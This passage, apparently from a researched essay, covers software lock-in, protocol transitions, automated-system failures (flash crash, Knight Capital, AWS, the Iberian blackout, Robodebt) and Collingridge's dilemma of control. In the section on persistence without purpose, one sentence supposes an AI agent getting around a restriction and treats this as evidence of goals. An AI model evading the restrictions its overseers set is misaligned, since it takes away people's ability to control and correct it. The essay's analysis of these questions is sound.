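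*An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) looked for the same laws in collections of packages that programmers reuse. The number of updates held steady or grew, which fits the law of continuing change, and the law of increasing complexity got partial support. Another of Lehman's laws, that programs grow smoothly, has less support. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) found that a measure of disorder in open-source projects could change little over 200 changes to the code, then double and fall again within 50.

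Continuing change is the best supported of these laws. Increasing complexity is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that programmers on the tidier projects did the work needed to keep complexity down. Still, it means that an organisation has to keep paying for work that adds no new features, or it will gradually lose the ability to change its own software.

### Behaviour nobody promised

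One program uses another through an *interface*, whose documentation describes what the other program will do. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it visibly does, whether or not the documentation promises it. Programmers call this *Hyrum's law*. For example, a program might return a list of customers that happens to be in alphabetical order. If a colleague's billing program relies on that order, a harmless-looking change that alters it will make the billing program send out the wrong bills.

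The Windows version of the game SimCity contained a mistake of this kind, in which it read memory it had already returned to the operating system. This did no harm on older versions of Windows, which did not reuse the memory immediately, but it crashed the game on early versions of Windows 95. Microsoft couldn't correct the copies people already owned. According to the programmer Joel Spolsky, who heard the story from one of the game's developers, Microsoft instead added code to Windows that checked for SimCity and delayed reusing memory while it ran.

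Some makers try to stop such dependence before it starts. The designers of the programming language Go made programs read through certain tables in a random order, so that nobody could rely on a particular order. Linus Torvalds, who began the Linux operating system, instead forbids changes that break programs people already use. Either way, popularity reduces the makers' freedom to change their software. New users can make it more valuable through network effects, but each may also rely on some detail that the makers would like to change.

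### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s often wrote years with two digits because storage was expensive. A standard punched card held 80 characters, and leaving out the "19" saved six characters in a record with three dates. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had been proud of the space he saved. He said it had not occurred to him that anyone would use the programs for more than a few years.

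Storage soon became cheap, but the two-digit format stayed. New programs had to read the old files, and a department that switched to four digits alone would have produced records that other departments' programs could not read. This was an ordinary case of lock-in, except that the format would start causing errors in 2000. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99 to get 34. A year later, it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65.

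The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned in print in 1971 about the problem of storing years as two digits. The US Social Security Administration began repairs in 1989, but most organisations waited until the mid-1990s. Programmers then had to search millions of lines of code for dates, often with little documentation. The thorough repair was to store every year as four digits. A cheaper one, called *windowing*, left the data unchanged and made the program read, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and everything else as the 1900s. Windowing only postponed the problem, and in January 2020 New Scientist reported failures that it traced to programs whose window had ended with 2019.

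The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. In November 1999, the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion for 1995 to 2001.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether this shows that the money spent on preparations was well spent or wasted. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of it was wasted. Countries such as Italy and Russia, and many small businesses, had prepared far less but also had few serious failures. He thought organisations could have repaired many of their less important systems more cheaply by waiting until those systems failed.

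Defenders such as Martyn Thomas, who worked on the problem for Deloitte, replied that testers had found and corrected many serious faults beforehand. The comparison between countries is also less decisive than it looks, because countries that spent little generally depended less on computers, and they could use software that American suppliers had already corrected.

Waiting for software to fail before repairing it is reasonable only if somebody will notice the failure. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with a date fault miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results before staff discovered the error in May 2000. The case for repairing the systems of hospitals, banks and power companies in advance is strong. Nobody has shown that all the money spent on repairs worldwide was necessary, and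 it is probably too late to find out.

### Two changes of Internet protocol

A *protocol* is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages, and two computers can communicate directly only if they follow the same one. The ARPANET, the American military research network from which the Internet grew, originally used the protocol NCP. In January 1983 it switched to TCP/IP, which could also link it to other networks.

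The switch from NCP to TCP/IP took years to prepare, though people often describe it as happening in a single day. Vint Cerf, one of TCP/IP's designers, recalled in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (2009) that he had spent almost five years getting programmers to write TCP/IP for as many operating systems as possible before pressing for a compulsory change.

In *NCP/TCP transition plan*, Postel (1981) gave the organisations on the network about a year to switch from the old protocol, NCP, to the new one, TCP. The network had some 200 *hosts*, or connected computers, and Postel expected 250 by the end of the transition. Many hosts would run both protocols for a time, and relay computers would pass messages between hosts that had only NCP and hosts that had only TCP.

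Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the sizes of those two groups. If the 200 hosts had immediately split in half, the result would have been 10,000. Because he expected most hosts to run both protocols, his forecast peaked at only 3,825, in September 1982, and fell to zero by the deadline. He called the calculation "rather speculative", but it explains why a period of running both systems makes a change much easier.

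The network's managers could also enforce the deadline. Cerf recalled that they cut off NCP twice during 1982 to prove it. A notice reproduced in self-issued.info's *Arpanet Protocol Thread* warned users at Carnegie Mellon University of a 48-hour test on 13 December that would disconnect hosts with only NCP.

Malis (2020), in *Question*, described spending New Year's Day of 1983 turning off NCP for one host after another and taking calls from unhappy site managers. Some hosts had official permission to keep using NCP for a while. Braden, in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, reported that the switch was uneventful for the main computer at UCLA, but the operations manager at another Californian site worked around the clock for several days fixing bugs. Malis also quotes a colleague, Alex McKenzie, who wrote that the conversion was complete by June.

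Engineers have been trying to change part of the same system ever since. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and in the early 1990s engineers realised that they would run out. By the middle of the decade they had specified a replacement, IPv6, with 2^128 addresses, more than anyone can foresee needing. "And then nothing happened," Huston and Michaelson wrote in *IPv6 Deployment* (2008).

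On 28 March 2026, 50.1 per cent of Google's users reached its services over IPv6, the first time the share had passed half. Jacobs, in *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time*, reported that it then ranged between 45 and 50 per cent. APNIC, which distributes Internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, measured 42 per cent in April. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to weighting, since APNIC adjusts its sample for the number of Internet users in each country. It suggests treating the two figures as the ends of the likely range.

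Root.cz's *Google hlásí 50 % uživatelů přistupujících po IPv6* gives the share of Google users connecting over IPv6 as about 7 per cent ten years ago and 30 per cent five years ago. The share therefore rose by 23 percentage points in the first five years and 20 in the next, although Jacobs thought the change was starting to speed up. It also differs widely between countries, at about 86 per cent in France and only 9 per cent in Slovakia.

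IPv6 is slow to replace IPv4 because a computer that has only one cannot communicate directly with a computer that has only the other. A company that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep running IPv4 until nearly everyone else has moved. It pays for the change immediately but gets much of the benefit only when others adopt IPv6 too.

A company can also deal with the shortage alone. *Network address translation* lets many devices share one public address. It adds complexity, but a network can use it without waiting for the others. The shortage now costs money too. In 2024, Amazon began charging customers $0.005 an hour for each IPv4 address, or about $44 a year, which matters to a firm that needs thousands.

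APNIC argues that slow adoption does not mean IPv6 has failed. It points out that established companies had already paid for IPv4 equipment and wanted to make full use of it, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Jio, often found it cheaper to start with IPv6. Together, however, these decisions have left the Internet with the cost of running two protocols and translating between them, and APNIC agrees that one protocol would be simpler.

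In 1983 a single agency could disconnect any host that refused to change. The Internet now joins more than 70,000 separately run networks, and no one can order them all to switch. A few large companies still have considerable influence, though. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of the website hosts it measured are now reachable over IPv6, mostly because big hosting and cloud providers turned it on.

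### Equipment that blocks new protocols

The Internet's designers meant the network to carry messages without examining their contents. But translation boxes, which share one address among many users, have to read part of each message to know where to send it, and *firewalls*, which filter traffic for security, read more. Many of these devices discard anything they do not recognise, so new kinds of message often fail to get through, a problem engineers call *ossification*.

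Michio Honda and colleagues tested paths across the Internet in 2011 and found equipment interfering with TCP on at least a quarter of them. SCTP, a newer protocol with several advantages over TCP, has hardly spread on the public Internet, partly because many home routers and firewalls do not support it.

The people who designed TLS 1.3, a 2018 update to the encryption that protects websites, met the same problem. Under the old rules, a browser sent the newest version number it supported, and an older server was supposed to reply with the newest version it supported. Some servers and firewalls instead dropped the connection when they received an unfamiliar number. This fault had gone unnoticed while the number stayed the same. To avoid it, the designers left "1.2" in the old version field, put the real version number elsewhere, and made the opening messages resemble those of a resumed 1.2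 connection.

Since then engineers have tried to keep such equipment from relying on assumptions that would block later changes. Google's Chrome browser includes random, meaningless values in the list of options it offers, so that a server that rejects unfamiliar values will fail early, while its owner can still fix it. QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, encrypts almost everything that a device along the way might otherwise examine. It also travels inside UDP, and so depends on an old protocol that most equipment already lets through.

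### Code its author cannot recall

A programmer who publishes a program can correct the original but has no power over other people's copies. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, discovered this when, on 2 November 1988, he released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. According to the appeals court that later upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and meant the worm to attract little attention.

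Morris programmed each new copy of the worm to check whether the computer already had one, so that the worm would not overload computers. A system administrator could have defeated the worm by making a computer always report that it had a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that report.

The court found that Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. A computer checked 70 times would acquire about ten extra copies, each of which would search for more computers. Machines across the country slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet, though that figure began as a guess.

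When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. The worm was following his rule exactly, with no aims of its own. Morris could not stop the worm himself, but system administrators removed it within days.

### Programs on a blockchain

Some programmers deliberately make their code impossible to recall. A *blockchain* is a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in identical copies, and a *smart contract* is a program stored on it that can hold and pay out money. Users may trust such a program more if they know its author cannot change the rules later, but this also prevents the author from correcting mistakes.

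In the spring of 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a smart contract called the DAO. They were to vote on which projects it would finance. The DAO's terms stated that its code took precedence over any description of it.

When investors withdrew money, the code paid them before reducing their balances. On 17 June, someone exploited this with a program that responded to each payment by requesting another. If an account holds 100 coins and the contract pays out ten times before it updates the record, the owner receives 1,000. The thief diverted about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, but the contract's rules froze the money for several weeks.

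Ethereum's developers proposed new software that would move the money to a contract from which investors could recover it. In an online poll that weighted votes by holdings, 87 per cent of the votes were in favour, but the owners of only about 5 per cent of all ether took part. The poll was not binding, and the change took effect on 20 July because the operators of most of the network's computers installed the new software. A minority refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the ledger, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

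Tornado Cash raised the question of what a government can do about such a program. It is a *mixer*, which pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't match withdrawals to deposits. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its main contracts. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. Six users sued the Treasury over the sanctions.

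The sanctions law applies to property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. According to the law firm BCLP, the district court sided with the Treasury because the group behind Tornado Cash earned revenue from the contracts. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling. According to Greenberg Traurig (2024), it held that contracts nobody can alter are not property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. Morgan Lewis (2024) notes that Tornado Cash also had contracts its operators could still change, but the users had based their case on the unalterable ones.

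The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Governments could prosecute the mixer's developers more easily than they could control its code. A Dutch court had already sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 an American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges.

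"Unalterable" is slightly too strong for these contracts. The DAO case implies that the operators of Ethereum's computers could override Tornado Cash too, if enough of them agreed. But they acted in 2016 to return stolen money to a large group of investors, and a request from one government would probably divide them much more deeply.

### Does AI make old code easier to replace?

A program's language used to be one of its most lasting features, because changing it meant rewriting the whole program. A 2026 project suggests that this is no longer always true. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

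*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days with Claude Fable 5, an unreleased AI model. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes in it. The model use would have cost around $165,000 at list prices, or about 31 cents a line. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, and said that Bun would never have spent that time.

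This is the author's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025. Some of it has outside support. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code, an Anthropic program that includes Bun, on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files. That confirms the new version is in use, but not what it cost or how reliable it is.

Bun was also an unusually good candidate. Its existing tests were written in a language that did not depend on Zig and made more than a million checks, so the model could use them to measure its progress against the old version. Even so, Sumner counted 19 new faults, all since fixed. In one, the old code had ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text, but the new code crashed on it. In another, the new code had a lower limit on the number of file names, and some users' projects exceeded it. In both cases, people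 had relied on the old behaviour without knowing it.

Old business software often lacks such tests. Much of it is written in COBOL, a language from 1959, and the code may be the only complete record of how a bank calculates interest. There is little independent evidence on how well AI converts this code, and many of the success stories come from companies that sell the service. Even a correct translation doesn't show whether the bank still wants a rule, or whether another program depends on a mistake in it.

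Code is also only part of what an organisation has to move. In April 2018 the British bank TSB transferred about five million customers to a new computer system. The records moved successfully, but the new system failed under real use and locked up to 1.9 million people out of their accounts. The bank already had its new code when the transfer began, and better code translation would not have shown that the system wasn't ready. IPv6 is a similar case on a larger scale, since nearly every computer and phone sold today already includes the software for it.

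## How do automated systems do things nobody decided?

Nobody at TSB decided to lock customers out of their accounts, and more testing would probably have prevented it. But in *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no amount of care can prevent every serious failure.

### Normal accidents

Perrow's main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The pumps that carried water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on both backup lines closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the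 core melted.

Each of these faults was small enough for the operators to handle on its own. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It had *complex interactions*, meaning its parts could affect each other in ways nobody had planned and operators could not see. It also had *tight coupling*, meaning its parts were connected so directly that a fault could spread before anyone could intervene. A system can have one property without the other. A university has many complex interactions, but staff can usually take a few days to fix a timetabling error. A dam is tightly coupled to the valley below it, but engineers can understand fairly easily how it might fail.

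When a system has both properties, operators do not have the time they need to work out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are common. He also thought managers of such systems faced an impossible task, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a rehearsed plan immediately.

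Safeguards can cause accidents because each one is another part that can fail or interfere with the rest. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and one extra safety device adds another 100. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added late as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

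Backups can also fail together. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if a single maintenance error disables both pumps once in 10,000 attempts, they will fail together about a hundred times as often. Each backup therefore adds less safety than it appears to, though a plant would not necessarily be safer without it.

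### Can organisations prevent them?

Perrow placed industries on a chart of complexity and coupling by his own judgement. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that without a way to measure these properties, anyone can decide after an accident that the system must have had both. He also thought the theory explained very few accidents. Perrow himself excluded the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which he attributed to more ordinary failures. Hopkins doubted that the theory explained even Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake about the water. They recovered in time, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

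A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, crews train constantly, and even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. When the deck gets busy, decisions pass from senior officers to whoever knows most about the problem. The crew can therefore both improvise and follow a rehearsed plan, a combination Perrow had thought nearly impossible.

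Perrow replied that he had called accidents inevitable, not frequent, so a good safety record did not refute him. He also thought some of these systems were less tightly coupled than they looked, since a controller can keep aircraft well apart and make them wait.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the Berkeley group, but he found so many near misses that he sided mostly with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the base fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal to launch fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

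Near misses are ambiguous evidence, because somebody did prevent each disaster. A theory consistent with any number of safe years is also very hard to refute. It is more useful as a guide to where automation might go wrong. Financial markets offer a good test because they record every trade.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their report at length.

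A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

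Many of the early buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms seldom hold many contracts for long, so at 2:41 they began selling too. Their trades raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. If 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with this rule sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then trade the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, even though no new investor is buying.

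By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were doing just that. In about 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by 1.7 per cent in roughly the same time. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's safety system paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Some individual shares kept falling. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, which was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped together, almost nobody was left to buy. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were ones that dealers had entered to meet a formal duty to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

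*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade. It found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last offers at each price before slower traders could reach them. The researchers could not measure what this cost other dealers because the CFTC had shut off academic access to the data. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

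The fund's program failed at sensing, one part of a working control loop, because it measured volume rather than how many people wanted to buy. The fund could have chosen a slower program, or stopped this one at any moment before it finished at about 2:51. The company had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size, partly by hand. But only an exchange or a regulator could make everyone pause together, and the existing market-wide limits did not take effect that day. The SEC soon approved five-minute pauses for any large company's shares that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

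### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error through several small changes to Knight's software.

The old program, Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares it had bought or sold to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

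In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg started. It could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending new orders to the market as fast as it could.

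While the system was still trading, Knight's engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and began to process their orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Its loss averaged roughly $10 million for every minute the program ran.

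Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff could see the account growing but could not tell why. Knight's staff were the only people in a position to stop the system quickly, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

This accident fits Perrow's theory only in part. The interaction between a reused setting and a forgotten program was hard to foresee, and trading was tightly coupled. But the SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that fault without considering whether its other systems needed better controls. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the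 findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The fault at Amazon began in automation that had to keep working even if part of it failed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and many of its own services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Other computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the Internet's address book. AWS explained the fault in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

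One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these lists into use. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the service can survive the loss of any one. Before it starts, each Enactor checks that its list is newer than the one in use.

Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. While it worked through an old list, another Enactor installed a much newer list and started deleting outdated ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new list with its old one. It had checked the date, but so much earlier that the result was no longer valid. The clean-up process then deleted the old list, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

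The failure began at 11:48 p.m., and AWS engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. By then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that each attempt timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines.

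Another safeguard then made the outage worse. Automatic checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, marked them as faulty and removed them from service, then restored them when the next check succeeded. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off the automatic removals, and connections recovered. The main disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. The outage also affected outside services, including the messaging app Signal, which was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

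The Enactors' instructions were correct and their goals did not conflict, but they acted on outdated information. The later failures came more from a lack of capacity, because the recovery created more work than the system could process. Only Amazon's engineers could stop the failure at its source, though customers who kept copies of their data in another region could avoid some of the harm. Amazon disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them. The company is the only source for these details, but it had little reason to invent a fault that reflects badly on its own design.

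### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call this *reactive power*, and too much of it raises the voltage. Power lines tend to produce it when they carry little current. Generators can absorb it, and so can *shunt reactors*, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high.

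Earlier that day the grid had begun to oscillate, with voltage and power swinging up and down. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with agreed measures. These also raised the voltage, which at first stayed within the permitted range. The operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the swings. They had to switch these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Many wind and solar plants could not help control the voltage, because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Some conventional power stations also gave less help than the rules required, and faced no penalty.

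At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. Another 727 megawatts in Badajoz followed at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second later. Generators have protective equipment that disconnects them when the voltage is too high. Power Magazine explains that each disconnection left less equipment to absorb reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Within 27 seconds of the loss around Granada, the last line to France had failed.

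The emergency plans worked as designed but could not help. They disconnected customers, which can save a grid that is short of power, but this grid's voltage was too high. The voltage was more than 10 per cent above its reference level for 16 seconds, according to a passage from the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). That was too short to count as a violation under the official system for classifying incidents, which requires high voltage to last more than 30 seconds.

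Control failed mainly because the grid lacked usable capacity to regulate voltage. Nobody could have intervened by hand in the last few seconds, but Spain's grid operator might have prevented the cascade by connecting more shunt reactors earlier, and regulators could have acted years before to require wind and solar plants to respond to voltage. Spain also tolerated up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage could rise only a little further before generators disconnected.

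Perrow had put electricity grids on the simple side of his chart, near dams. The blackout suggests that he was wrong or that grids have become more complex since 1984, and either possibility supports Hopkins's complaint about measurement. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout*, the investigators could not find out why most of the wind and solar plants in the later losses disconnected, although high-voltage protection was involved. Their report does not assign legal blame.

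### Robodebt

An automated process can also run for years because officials do not want to find out that it is wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on it in July 2023.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. Under the scheme, a computer compared the two sets of records and asked people to explain any difference. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the computer divided the yearly income equally among 26 fortnights.

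Suppose a woman earned A$2,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of A$33,800 averages A$1,300 a fortnight. By that average, she had earned A$16,900 while reporting no income, so the calculation produced a debt she did not owe. Officials had once used averaging less often and checked more cases with employers, but the new scheme left recipients to disprove the debts.

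Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, at first told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet said no change was needed. The Commission found that Morrison had not asked why the advice had changed, and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding.

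Officials had several later chances to stop. After newspapers reported false debts in early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but the Commission found that the departments had misled him about the legal advice. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Officials neither appealed nor changed the practice. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft.

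The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful. A federal judge later found that the scheme had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without a legal basis.

People made the decisions behind this scheme, even though no official examined each debt. Some chose the method, and others kept it going after receiving legal warnings. The computer followed their instructions. The departments' control loop failed because officials did not act on evidence that the scheme was wrong, and sometimes kept that evidence from others. Ministers or senior officials could have stopped it on any working day, so it was the easiest of these systems to switch off, yet it ran the longest.

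### Persistence without purpose

One way to test whether something has a goal is to put an obstacle in its way. A dog that wants to get into the kitchen will try another door if the first is shut. When the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds, the mutual fund's program did not look for another market. Power Peg started running on seven more servers because Knight's engineers removed the code that had kept it inactive, and it neither helped nor hindered them.

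The fund's program comes closest to having a purpose, since it kept selling until it reached its target of 75,000 contracts. But the fund had set that target, and the surprise was what happened to the market during the selling. The people behind Robodebt also had purposes, such as saving public money and avoiding embarrassment, which explain why the scheme lasted.

A system that keeps doing harm after people want it to stop may therefore just lack a rule for stopping, or its managers may refuse to use one. An AI agent that got around a restriction would be stronger evidence of a goal than one that carried on as before.

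## Can an entrenched system be changed or shut down?

Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time because nobody outside the government had built anything around it. Railways and road networks are much harder to change because people build their lives and businesses around them. The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why attempts to change such systems so often come too late.

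Collingridge's *dilemma of control* is that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, governments in 1908 could have altered how people designed and used cars at little cost, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, too many other technologies depended on the car, a condition he called *entrenchment*.

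### Keeping technologies correctable

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could correct later, since he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his test for this: people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it at little expense.

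Some warning signs are visible before any harm appears. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports that Collingridge looked for long building times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast of growth then seems to have been right.

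He accepted that flexibility is expensive. Suppose a region can build one large power station for $1 billion or ten small ones, one after another, for $120 million each. If it needs all ten, the small stations cost $200 million more. If demand stops growing after the fourth, the region spends only $480 million and saves $520 million. The small stations have the lower expected cost if the chance of such a stall is above about 28 per cent.

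Croy's main objection is that somebody has to estimate that chance, and Collingridge had said that such predictions were impossible. Croy added that unforeseen mistakes might be trivial, and that an urgent goal, such as a cure for AIDS, can justify a less flexible approach. He recommended developing some correctable options without requiring every technology to be correctable. Croy is right that deciding how much to give up for flexibility requires such a prediction. But a planner can see, without predicting a reactor's effects, that it takes ten years to build, so Collingridge's warning signs are still useful.

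Other critics doubt that knowledge always improves as control weakens. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that knowledge and control vary separately from case to case. A new type of engine may emit familiar pollutants, so regulators can understand its main risks from the start. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers could not predict every accident, but a fairly small number of competent organisations could add several layers of protection. The article counts both industries as successes but concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

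Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was vague about when "early" ends and "late" begins. They also question his idea that the controller stands outside the technology, since researchers make choices about it from the beginning. The dilemma is best seen as a common difficulty rather than a strict rule, because people have sometimes changed systems long after they became entrenched.

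### The railways of the American South

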